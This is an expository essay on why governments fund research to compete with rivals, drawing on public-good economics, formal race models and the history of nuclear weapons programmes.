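# Why governments fund science to keep up with rivals: theory, history and evidence

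## What it means to fund science relative to a rival

Governments fund scientific research hoping for economic growth, better medicine and stronger armed forces. They also watch what other governments spend and achieve, and sometimes set their own budgets in response. Economists, historians and political scientists disagree about how much public research spending these comparisons explain, and about what the research is worth once the rivalry has faded.

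Two decisions from 2025 show the difference between funding research for its returns and funding it because of a rival. In October, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its estimate of those returns. *The value of public R&D* (2025) estimates that each £1 of civil public research brings the country £8 in net economic benefits in the long run. The department's analysts started from a study in which £100 million of public research raised private-sector productivity by £40 million a year after six years. They added the private research that public money draws in, about £2 for every £1, and what that research earns in turn. They counted benefits over 60 years, assumed that the value of public research decays by 5% a year, and did not factor in any rival's spending. DSIT (2025) then opened its budget plans to 2030 with the same £8 figure.

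In June of the same year the US Senate Commerce Committee proposed almost $10 billion for NASA. The committee's *Budget Reconciliation Talking Points & Messaging* gives the purpose as "to win the new space race with China" and offers no estimate of a return. The chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to ensure that "the U.S. – not China" was first to reach Mars and first to return to the Moon, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Budget Reconciliation Text*. President Trump signed the increase into law on 4 July, as Astronomy reported in *Congress adds Artemis funding to Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill"*.

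### Terms

Official statistics on research and development (R&D) combine basic research, applied research and development. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation (NSF), defines basic research as systematic study aimed at fuller knowledge, with no specific application in mind. Applied research is done to find ways to meet a specific, recognised need. Development turns knowledge into products, processes or weapons. In the American statistics, research counts as basic or applied depending on the objective of the agency that funds it, so the same experiment on a heat-resistant alloy can be basic under one sponsor and applied under another.

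The line between military research, which serves defence, and civilian research, which serves everything else, is also blurred. Moon funding comes from a civilian agency's budget, even though the committee defended it as part of a contest with China.

R&D intensity is a country's R&D spending as a share of its GDP. In *We're in a Race with China*, the Association of American Universities (AAU), a lobby for research universities, says that American research investment relative to GDP has levelled off over five years while China's has kept growing. Intensity makes large and small economies comparable, but it can mislead when comparing rivals because it doesn't show total spending. A country that spends 2% of a $20 trillion economy has twice the research budget of one that spends 4% of a $5 trillion economy.

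A state's absolute gain from research is its own net benefit, and its relative gain is that net benefit minus its rival's. Suppose a programme costs the home country 4 and brings it benefits worth 10, but also brings benefits worth 8 to a rival that can use the results. The home country's absolute gain is 6, but it ends up 2 worse off relative to the rival. A government that cares only about its own benefit would fund the programme, while one that cares only about its lead would not.

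### Why states fund science at all

The standard argument treats knowledge as a public good. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing research, defines public goods by two properties. One person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and stopping others from using it is costly. Economists call the first property "non-rival", a term unrelated to rivalry between states. Some of the benefits therefore reach people who did not pay, and these benefits are called spillovers. Someone who relies on spillovers while paying less is free riding.

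The political version of the case came from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the American wartime research office. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and asked the federal government to fund it in universities, citing disease, national security and jobs. Rivalry was part of his argument from the start. He called basic science "absolutely essential to national security", as Tufts Now (2025) recounts, and worried about a nation that depends on others for it. Laird (2020), in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems*, a history of American research funding, describes Bush as a skilled political operator who put military advantage alongside health and prosperity. Bush also knew it was too simple to say that basic research flows into technology, but he said it because it persuaded politicians.

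Economists supplied the theory later. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) both argued that markets underfund research. Arrow gave three reasons.

Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure it, because insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Its product is also hard to own. Buyers cannot judge information without seeing it, and once they have seen it they have no need to pay for it. Patents help only in part. If someone discovers that a metal resists heat, another inventor may test chemically related metals, and no workable patent law would make the second inventor pay for the hint. Information also costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to reuse, so its efficient price is close to zero, and no firm would produce it at that price.

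All three problems are worst for basic research, whose only use is as an input to more research. Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, should pay for it. That body should spend until another pound or dollar on research does no more good than the same money spent elsewhere. Arrow admitted that such calculations are tenuous and thought the best one could do was estimate future returns from past ones, which is roughly what DSIT did six decades later. Under this rule, a rival's budget matters only because foreign discoveries change what remains worth discovering.

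The theory still has Cold War origins. Arrow and Nelson both worked on it at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that grew out of the US Air Force. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) called the two papers period pieces that too readily explained universities and public laboratories as responses to market failure, though he still agreed with most of their claims.

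### Letting the rival pay

Applied between countries, the public-good case for funding science has the awkward implication that a government should welcome a rival's research spending and perhaps trim its own. If Chinese physicists publish a discovery, American engineers can read it, and American taxpayers have saved the cost.

*If Science Is a Public Good, Let China Pay for It*, published by the libertarian Mises Wire, made this argument against opponents of the White House's proposed research cuts for 2027, which would have reduced the NSF's budget by about 55%. Representative Zoe Lofgren had said that the cuts would "hand over our competitiveness to our adversaries". The essay replies that markets can supply science if it is not a public good, and that Americans gain from discoveries made anywhere if it is. It concludes that appeals to competitiveness are demands for prestige and leverage,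 and therefore arguments about power. The Adam Smith Institute's *How gloriously rich China is making us all* likewise argues, more cheerfully, that we should applaud China for bearing the cost while everyone gets richer.

People can accept that research benefits other countries and still want to compete with them. In *Time for an "America First" Science and Technology Policy*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that most of the benefit of basic research goes abroad and that China free rides on American discoveries. ITIF recommended that the United States do more free riding itself and move money towards applied work whose benefits stay at home.

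Arrow's paper doesn't justify wanting to stay ahead of China, and the objection is sound to that extent. But an argument about power can still be a good one, and Bush made it openly. The dilemma also treats research as either wholly public or wholly private, and three replies rely on the fact that it can be partly both.

One argument for funding research that a rival is already doing is that a country needs its own researchers to make use of foreign results. Much of the best evidence for this comes from the biochemist Terence Kealey, although he opposes state funding. In Cato Unbound's *The Case against Public Science* (2013), he cites a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of 48 products that New England firms had copied. Copying cost on average 65% as much as the original invention. Kealey also cites the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied the spread of a type of laser in 1971 and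 found nobody who had built one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory that already had one working. Much of what researchers know is tacit, and people acquire it by doing research. The National Research Council likewise says that firms do basic research partly to follow the frontier and uncover rivals' technical secrets.

Kealey draws the opposite policy conclusion from these facts, arguing that if copying is expensive, research is not much of a public good and firms will pay for it themselves. Part of that case is weak. To bring the full cost of copying up to 100%, Kealey adds a 35% "down payment" for the copier's own earlier research, but that figure is just the remainder needed to reach 100%, and nobody measured it. Still, as copying gets harder, a country has more reason to keep a national research base, while the market-failure case for the state to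 fund it gets weaker. To absorb foreign work, a government needs to keep enough good people in each field to understand what the rival has done, but this need is not a reason to match the rival's budget.

Another reply is that the inventor has a lead while others copy. In Mansfield's sample, copying took about 70% as long as the original invention. If a rival took ten years to develop a weapon, a country copying it at that pace would spend seven years without it. The same delay matters less for a new drug, because people still get the drug eventually. Lead time therefore matters most for weapons and for industries where the early firm keeps the market. Racing for it can also be wasteful. The National Research Council describes how competing companies organise research for speed and duplicate one another's work, and how the prize for arriving first can far exceed the benefit to society of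 having the result a little sooner. States can waste money in the same way.

The last reply is that some results never become public. Classified weapons research and trade secrets do not spill over as journal articles do, at least not quickly, so a rival's spending on them does not benefit anyone else. But some information still gets out, and the National Research Council points out that merely knowing something can be done is an important step towards finding out how.

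Together, the replies make a much stronger case for national capability, development work and secret military research than for spending more on open basic science because a rival does. Some advocates of competition agree. Robert Atkinson (2026), ITIF's founder, told the Senate Commerce Committee that competition with China requires the United States to abandon Bush's model of investigator-led basic research.

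### What the evidence would have to show

Economists call two governments' research budgets strategic substitutes if one government spends less when the other spends more, as a free rider would, and strategic complements if it spends more, as in an arms race. The public-good case on its own predicts substitutes, while rivalry predicts complements.

The need to absorb foreign science can also make one country's research budget rise with another's. As China publishes more research, people who can read and test it become more valuable to the United States, and this would be true even if China were an ally. An American budget that rises with China's could therefore reflect either rivalry or the need to absorb Chinese science. It would look much more like rivalry if the American budget did not also respond to an equal advance in Germany.

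If rivalry drives research budgets, then:

1. Spending should rise when a rival advances, fairly soon afterwards, and by more than it does when a friendly country makes the same advance.
2. Spending should fall, or at least stop growing, when the threat recedes.
3. The money should favour fields with military or prestige value over fields that are merely useful.

The third test requires some idea of which fields those are. ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026) ranks industries by strategic value, with defence first, then those with both military and civilian uses, such as aerospace, and toys, caskets and running shoes near the bottom. Fields are harder to rank by prestige. *Ted Cruz pushes back on NASA budget cuts* reported Cruz's claim that losing the Moon to China would "make Sputnik look mild", referring to the Soviet satellite of 1957. The 2025 NASA money fits the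 test rather well. The White House had asked to cut the agency's science budget by nearly half. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Committee Wants to Keep Gateway, SLS and Orion*, the committee's bill put its billions into human spaceflight and gave science almost nothing.

Speeches are poor evidence of why governments fund science, because people who want research money use whichever argument works. In the 1930s the physicist Karl Compton was already comparing American research funding unfavourably with Russia's and Japan's. Time reported that in 1957 the NSF argued for more basic research partly on the ground that a larger share of Soviet scientists did it. The AAU warns of a race with China, but it also argues that public research funding brings a return, with each public dollar followed by $3 of private research. A politician who repeats either argument may believe it, or may have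 wanted the spending anyway.

The tests can also fail, as the first one seems to in a recent case. In *Reverse Sputnik*, Burrows counts more than 7,800 research grants that the Trump administration terminated or froze in its first year back in office, while China was catching up or pulling ahead in several technologies. A defender of the rivalry account could answer that the same White House asked for about $1.5 trillion for defence in its 2027 budget, so the rivalry was moving money between fields. That answer is legitimate only if the account predicted the shift in advance, because an account that counts both increases and cuts as responses to China explains nothing.

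### Other reasons budgets move

Economic growth is the most obvious alternative explanation. Richer countries spend more on research, and Kealey even says that GDP per capita mainly determines the funding of pure science, whatever governments do. If two rivals grow rich in the same decades, their research budgets will rise together even if neither responds to the other. Kealey also denies that public research pays, citing a 2003 OECD study of 21 economies that found no effect on growth, while DSIT relies on estimates of large returns. That dispute matters less for the question of motive, because a finance ministry can fund research for the sake of growth as long as it believes in the return.

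Disease and public demand can raise research budgets without a foreign rival. The historian Victoria Harden argues in Cato Unbound's *History Supports Government Funding for Public Health* (2013) that private philanthropy proved inadequate for American medical research early in the twentieth century. The budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, rose from under $3 million in 1945 to more than $52 million in 1950, by Laird's account. The Cold War was beginning then and may have increased government spending generally, but voters' fear of cancer is a simpler explanation for money spent on cancer. Governments also need science for their own work. In Cato Unbound's *State Will Always Need Science* (2013), David Guston rejects the public-good case but defends public research because a state has to regulate technology and settle disputes about it.

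Politicians may also support science spending because it brings money to their own states. Cruz represents Texas, and the bill meant to beat China to the Moon set aside $300 million for the Johnson Space Center there. Sen. Cornyn, the state's other senator, praised the package for keeping "the United States and Texas" in the lead (Sen. Cornyn's office, *Cornyn Lauds Texas Space Provisions Included in Senate's One Big Beautiful Bill*). Rivalry with China and regional interest are both reasons to back the same spending, so we can't tell from the vote alone which motive mattered. Comparing states might help. If regional interest drives support, then support should follow the contracts, and senators from states without a space centre should care less about the Moon, whatever China does.

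Existing programmes also create pressure for continued funding. Laird traces how federal grants for individual projects gave American universities a reason to expand. They hired researchers who needed grants and trained students who would later need them too. The number of American universities offering doctorates rose from 89 in 1945 to 425 in 2003. Demand for research money grew faster than any budget could, and every cut now hurt organised groups. This pressure makes the second test harder to interpret, because it can keep spending high long after the original reason has gone. If a budget stays high after the rival has collapsed, the rivalry may still explain its size.

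## Formal models of races in research spending

Economists and political scientists build formal models by writing down what a government wants and can do, then working out how much it would spend. Such models can show whether a government that watches its rival would behave differently from one that weighs only domestic costs and benefits. Most of them come from the study of arms races and international agreements, so applying them to research takes some care.

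### The weight on a rival's gain

The political scientist Joseph Grieco wanted to explain why states turn down agreements that would benefit them. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) he blamed anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. A partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. Grieco turned this worry into a formula for a state's utility, U, which is the quantity the state tries to make as large as possible:

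U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is the rival's payoff, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. A state with k = 0 cares only about its absolute gain. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

A government is considering two projects that each cost 3. Its utility is V + k(V − W), where V is its own country's payoff, W is the rival's, and k is the weight it puts on being ahead. Open research brings each country benefits worth 5. V is then 2 and W is 5, because the rival pays nothing, so the utility is 2 − 3k. A secret weapon is worth 2 to the home country and lowers the rival's payoff by 4, so V is −1, W is −4 and the utility is −1 + 3k. If k = 0, the government funds only the open research. If k = 1, it funds only the weapon, even though this leaves its own country worse off than funding neither.

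The government funds both when k is between 1/3 and 2/3, so a mild concern for relative position need not take funding away from open science. The programme in the earlier example, with payoffs of 6 and 8, has a utility of 6 − 2k, so even a government with k = 1 would fund it.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, used a similar calculation against Grieco, who had also written that a state will refuse an arrangement if it expects its partner to gain more. Suppose a state expects to gain 25 from cooperating and its partner expects 60. If the state weights the gap of 35 by k = 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it should accept. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens if the state refuses. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Two rivals facing the same epidemic might share research for the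 same reason.

The formula can also describe a wasteful race. Suppose both countries can build the secret weapon. If both do, each pays 3, gets 2 and loses 4 to the other's weapon, ending up at −5. If neither does, each stays at 0. With k = 0 nobody builds, because building lowers a government's utility by 1 whatever the rival does. With k = 1, building raises a government's utility by 2 whatever the rival does, so both build and end up at −5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did so.

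In this example, building adds the same amount to the home government's payoff whether or not the rival builds. The rival's weapon makes the home government worse off but gives it no new reason to spend. So k changes which projects a government funds, but it doesn't make its budget rise when the rival's does. The two budgets are strategic complements only if the rival's spending makes the home country's own spending more valuable. That could happen if falling far behind is much worse than falling a little behind.

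### Where the concern comes from

Grieco treated the concern for relative gains as part of what states want, but Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the situation they face. The states in Powell's model care only about their own payoffs, but a state that gains more in one round may be able to use force in the next. When the losses from fighting are small enough to make force a real option, agreements that would otherwise have worked break down. When the losses are too large, the same states cooperate and accept unequal gains.

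A numerical example shows how such a situation can produce k. Suppose that each unit by which the rival pulls ahead raises the chance of losing a war by 5 percentage points, and that defeat would mean a loss of 10. Each unit of the gap then brings an expected loss of 0.5, so the government acts as if k = 0.5. If better defences cut the added risk to 1 percentage point per unit, it acts as if k = 0.1, although its preferences have not changed.

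The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on Powell to compare states with firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or has a hundred competitors, and explain its prices by the market it is in. On this view, political scientists who argued over whether states pursue relative gains were arguing about assumptions, which observation could not settle, and should have asked what makes states more or less worried about a rival's gains, such as how easy it is to attack.

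Where k comes from is also the better question to ask about research budgets. If k is a fixed taste, a government should go on caring about its rival's science after the danger of war has passed. If k comes from the threat of force, the concern should fade with the threat, and it should be greater for missile guidance than for astronomy. A government that kept racing in astronomy would need some other motive, most obviously prestige, which Powell's model doesn't cover. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called that model constructive but objected that it ignores other important reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps.

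Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation between two states and can turn a harmless situation into a prisoner's dilemma, but found that the effect weakens when there are more than two competitors. For example, the home country might be one of eleven states and share its research programme with just one other. The home country gets 2, its partner gets 5 and the other nine get nothing. If W now stands for the average payoff of the other ten states, W is 0.5 and the home country's utility is 2 + 1.5k. The home country falls behind one state but moves ahead of nine, so the more it cares about relative position, the more it likes the deal.

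Open research is different because everyone can read it. If all ten of the other states get 5, the average is 5 again and the utility goes back to 2 − 3k, as with a single rival. A fellowship proposal in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, claims more generally that Snidal's conclusion fails for public goods. A proposal is weak evidence, but the arithmetic supports the claim in this simple case. Snidal's argument works best for joint projects with a closed membership, such as a shared telescope or an allied weapons programme.

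Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the realists' argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not need those assumptions. The dispute may not matter much for the contest between the United States and China. Snidal had already allowed that relative gains could shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate, and two states that each treat the other as the main competitor are close to the two-state case, even if there are many other countries.

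### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who studied the causes of war, skipped the question of motives and wrote down how each side reacts. If x and y are the two countries' yearly spending, then:

Change in x = ay − mx + g

Change in y = bx − ny + h

The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending. The numbers m and n measure how strongly the cost of each country's own spending restrains it, for example through taxpayers' resistance. Richardson thought of g and h as grievances that would lead a country to arm even against a disarmed neighbour. For research, they can stand for anything that raises the budget regardless of the rival, such as economic growth, fear of cancer or a senator's efforts to protect a space centre.

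Spending settles down if the product of the two drags, mn, is greater than the product of the two reactions, ab. Otherwise each increase provokes a larger one and the budgets grow without limit. No real budget can do that, so something outside the equations, such as bankruptcy or a treaty, would have to end the race.

If a = b = 1, m = n = 2 and g = h = 10, the condition holds, since mn = 4 is greater than ab = 1. Setting both changes to zero gives 2x = y + 10 and 2y = x + 10, so both countries spend 10. If the rival stops reacting (b = 0), it spends 5 regardless of what the home country spends, and the home country, which still reacts to the rival, spends 7.5. If the home country stops reacting too, it also spends 5. Rivalry therefore accounted for 5 of the home country's original 10, and 2.5 of that 5 existed only because the rival was reacting back.

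The rival's reaction also magnifies changes in the home country's spending that have nothing to do with the rival. Suppose a new enthusiasm for science raises g from 10 to 13. If the rival doesn't react, the home country's spending rises by 1.5, from 7.5 to 9. If the rival does react, the home country's spending rises by 2, from 10 to 12, and the rival's rises from 10 to 11. The same equations describe free riding when the reactions are negative. With a = b = −1, each country spends about 3.3 instead of the 5 it would spend if it ignored the other.

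The equations also predict that if the rival's spending falls to zero, the home country's will drift from 10 down to 5. But the years of high spending may have created universities and contractors who defend the budget, as Laird described. If this halves the drag from 2 to 1, the home country would keep spending 10 even without a rival.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, but governments sometimes do stop to think. They react to what a rival builds as well as what it spends, as the United States did when it answered Soviet missile defences with missiles that carried several warheads. When two rivals' budgets are both growing, an estimated reaction between them may reflect only economic growth.

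### Leaders and laggards

In Richardson's model, countries accumulate more of the same weapons. Koubi (1999) argued in *Military Technology Races* that rival great powers often race to develop better ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending in the early 1980s but about 80% of its military R&D. Between 1981 and 1987, the American defence budget grew by 38% in real terms, while military R&D spending doubled from about $21 billion to $42 billion. The major powers spent less than 1% of their military budgets on R&D before the Second World War, and the share grew to between 11% and 13% afterwards.

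Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, found that in a weapons race between two states, the leader outspends the laggard, both increase their efforts when the laggard catches up, and both devote the most resources to the weapon when they are level. This only partly fits the rivalry account, because it implies that research spending should rise when a rival catches up but fall when a rival breaks away from a level race.

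Economists had already found much the same in patent races. In the simplest models, two firms race for a patent and the winner gets the whole market. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in "Racing with Uncertainty" (1987) that the leader in such a race makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap closes.

Whether the leader spends more than its rival depends on what a state gets for coming second, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Each state chooses an effort, p, which is its chance of success this year. An effort of p costs 4p³, so a state has to spend eight times as much to double its chance. It should raise its effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected payoff, which here happens when 12p² equals the value of a success.

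Suppose the leader in a winner-takes-all race needs one more success to finish, and the laggard needs two. The leader has an even chance of finishing this year. If the leader finishes, a success by the laggard is worth nothing. Otherwise, a success brings the laggard level, which we can suppose is worth 3. The laggard's success is therefore worth 1.5 on average, and its best effort is about 0.35, at a cost of 0.18. If the leader's success is worth 4 to the leader, its best effort is about 0.58, at a cost of 0.77, more than four times what the laggard spends.

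Now suppose that the laggard can still build the weapon after the leader has it. Being one step away instead of two is especially valuable to a country whose enemy is already armed, so say it is worth 7. The laggard's success is now worth half of 7 plus half of 3, or 5 on average. Its best effort rises to about 0.65, at a cost of 1.08, and it outspends the leader by 40%. It spends more because its work is now most valuable if the leader gets the weapon first, whereas in a winner-takes-all race that work would be wasted. A full solution would also let the leader respond, but the reason for the reversal would be the same.

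So a government's spending should depend on what kind of race it thinks it is in. A country still gains a lot from being second to build nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union was, but much less from being second to reach the Moon. If this reasoning is right, a country that falls behind on a weapon it still needs should keep spending heavily, while one that falls well behind in a race for prestige should be tempted to give up or pick another race. A government may therefore fund the two kinds of race differently even if it talks about them in the same way.

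Koubi (1998) also finds that states can agree to limit research on a weapon only early, before any major breakthrough. This is discouraging for arms control, because a treaty would have to come while it is still unclear whether the weapon will work, when there may be little public concern about it.

### Races for a technology that could harm everyone

A state can also speed up by taking fewer safety precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety.

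The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. If one state's performance is 0.1 better than the other's, it wins 52% of the time with a decisiveness of 1, 62% with 5 and 88% with 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows how to build the technology and luck matters most, and high when the method is known and the better-equipped side will almost surely build it first.

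The winner then deploys the technology. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a one in five chance of causing one. If the winner succeeds, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the level of enmity, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. A disaster gives both states 0. With an enmity of 1, a state is therefore indifferent between a disaster and its rival's success.

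The simplest case is a perfectly decisive race in which both sides know each other's capability. The leader cuts its safety just far enough to stop the laggard from overtaking it, so its safety equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can be completely safe. One that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety of 0.5, and one that is 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

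Knowing about a rival can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three situations in which neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. When both capabilities are public, states that are far apart can take fewer risks, but states that are close take more and more risks to outdo each other. When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state takes large risks in case its rival is weak too. In one of their simulations, public information was safer when decisiveness was below about 6, and private information was safer above that. An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had found that public information was more dangerous between bitter enemies, but it assumed that the better performer always wins.

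Races were at least as safe when states knew nobody's capability, including their own, as when each knew only its own. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. Risk generally rose with decisiveness and with enmity. It also rose when the loser's tests could cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each side then benefited less from its own caution.

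The historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles to show the danger of private information. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles in 1957, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with their own 40, yet they went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Ignorance of the rival can't explain most of this build-up, because it came after American officials knew they were ahead.

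Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that states' capabilities are fixed, which is hard to reconcile with their own examples. They argue that such races are usually too short for a state to greatly increase its military budget. But they report that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, grew to 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and that NASA took more than 4% of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966. They suggest that a later model should let states choose how much to spend and whether to enter the race. Their current results are about how carefully a state does its research once it has the money. The model can't predict whether a government that doubled its budget in response to a rival would spend some of the extra money on safety or put all of it into speed.

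### What the models cannot show

The models' conclusions depend on assumed payoffs, and the models can't establish that any government had those payoffs. This makes claims about whether the leader or the laggard will spend more hard to test. If the laggard spends more, an analyst can say that second place had value, and if the leader spends more, that the winner took all. To test either explanation, the analyst would have to decide what second place was worth before looking at the budgets. Koubi's finding that both sides spend more when a laggard closes the gap is easier to test.

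Every model here treats the state as one person with one budget. The models leave out committees, universities and contractors, and nobody in them exaggerates a rival's progress to get money. But a general who wants a new missile has a reason to report that the enemy is close behind, since a close race brings more spending, as Koubi found in 1998. Even if the report is false, the state will spend as if there were a race.

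The races in these models also end when someone wins, for example by building a working weapon, whereas there is no agreed point at which a country has won at chemistry. A model could treat basic research as an early stage of a weapons programme, but this would leave out most of its value, which comes from uses nobody had in mind. The models also mostly leave out what happens to research after a rivalry ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, count only the outcome of the race and a possible disaster. If an abandoned missile project had trained a thousand engineers who went on to build civilian computers, their model would not count that later work as a benefit.

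## Records of decisions on nuclear weapons research

Officials write to one another more frankly than they speak to voters. Their minutes and memoranda record the reasons they gave for a programme at the time, and intelligence files can show whether they asked for money before or after the news that supposedly prompted the request. These records can't settle whether the programme would have been funded anyway. An official with several reasons for wanting a weapon will write down the most persuasive one, and some reasons go unrecorded. *MIRV* (Buchonnet, 1976), a classified history from the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, says that American missile decisions depended heavily on the "views, prejudices and convictions" of policymakers, and concedes that nobody recorded most of the evidence about them.

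### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt appointed a committee under the government physicist Lyman Briggs. The committee began with $6,000 for research.

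Large-scale funding came only after the summer of 1941, when a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. Vannevar Bush and his deputy, James Conant, then got rid of the Briggs committee, according to the Nuclear Museum, and by the autumn they were recommending a serious investigation. A key meeting took place the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, so the work was already under way when America's entry into the war made it more urgent. Physicists had feared Germany since 1939, but the British forecast gave the government a reason to think that money would produce a weapon.

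The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than four-fifths went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, cost about $74 million.

In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission in Strasbourg found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German physicist, which showed that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined it because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of the year. He is the only scientist known to have resigned because Germany was not close to having a bomb.

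By then the project had other purposes. Its overseers had discussed a Japanese fleet as a target as early as May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though Rotblat published this recollection four decades later. The money already spent was another reason to finish. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. Groves and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed President Truman on 25 April, two weeks before Germany surrendered. According to the historian Kuznick, Stimson talked about how governments would use the bomb and later control it.

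Fear of Germany is therefore a good explanation for why the project began, but not for why it continued. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the Soviet Union was becoming an enemy, so the case does not show that spending generally continues after rivalry ends.

### The Soviet Union and Britain

Stalin's government learned early what the British and Americans were doing. Spies passed on the British committee's findings in 1941. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that articles on fission had disappeared from Western journals, a sign that the work had become secret. The government restarted uranium research that autumn and put Igor Kurchatov in charge in 1943, but his laboratory stayed small.

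On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, and gave it broad powers to commandeer labour and materials. The first Soviet bomb, which copied the American plutonium design, exploded on 29 August 1949.

The end of the war with Germany complicates this case, because it freed resources in the same year. But peace alone hardly explains why a devastated country put a bomb ahead of so much rebuilding. The Soviet government had given Kurchatov a laboratory in response to intelligence reports of a rival's project, and it expanded his work into an industry in response to a rival's working weapon. This fits the models of a laggard that still needs the weapon.

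Britain's decision to build a bomb was a response to its American ally as well as to an enemy. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but in August 1946 an American law sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon cut off their access to nuclear information. When ministers met that October to discuss a plant for bomb material, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps objected to the cost. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, had just had a bruising conversation with Byrnes, by then the American Secretary of State. One official remembered Bevin saying that he did not want any successor to be talked to as Byrnes had talked to him, and that Britain must have a bomb with a Union Jack on top. A smaller group of ministers, without Dalton and Cripps, approved the bomb in January 1947.

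The official told that story decades later, and the minutes are more restrained. Ministers also feared the Soviet Union and could not be sure that the United States would defend them. Any of these reasons might have been enough, so the British case cannot show that status was decisive. It does show that a government may spend more when an ally advances so that the ally will take it seriously, which makes it harder to compare reactions to rivals with reactions to allies.

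### The hydrogen bomb

American physicists had discussed since 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite hydrogen and cause a far larger explosion. The idea received modest support until the Soviet test of 1949. Truman seems to have first heard of this "super" in early October that year, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. By then, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the American weapons programme, was reviewing all its work because of the Soviet explosion, as its chairman told Truman in November (Lilienthal, 1949, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*).

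The AEC had asked for advice from a committee of scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, reported that no member would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but the only way to be sure a design worked was to build and explode it. A working bomb would have no upper limit on its power. At the size under discussion it would devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would mean slaughtering civilians. Smaller versions would be no cheaper than ordinary atomic bombs.

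Six of the eight members who signed wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a superbomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. By this reasoning, a Soviet superbomb would leave the United States worse off but would not make an American one more valuable. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting all countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought it highly probable that the United States could detect another country's test even without inspectors.

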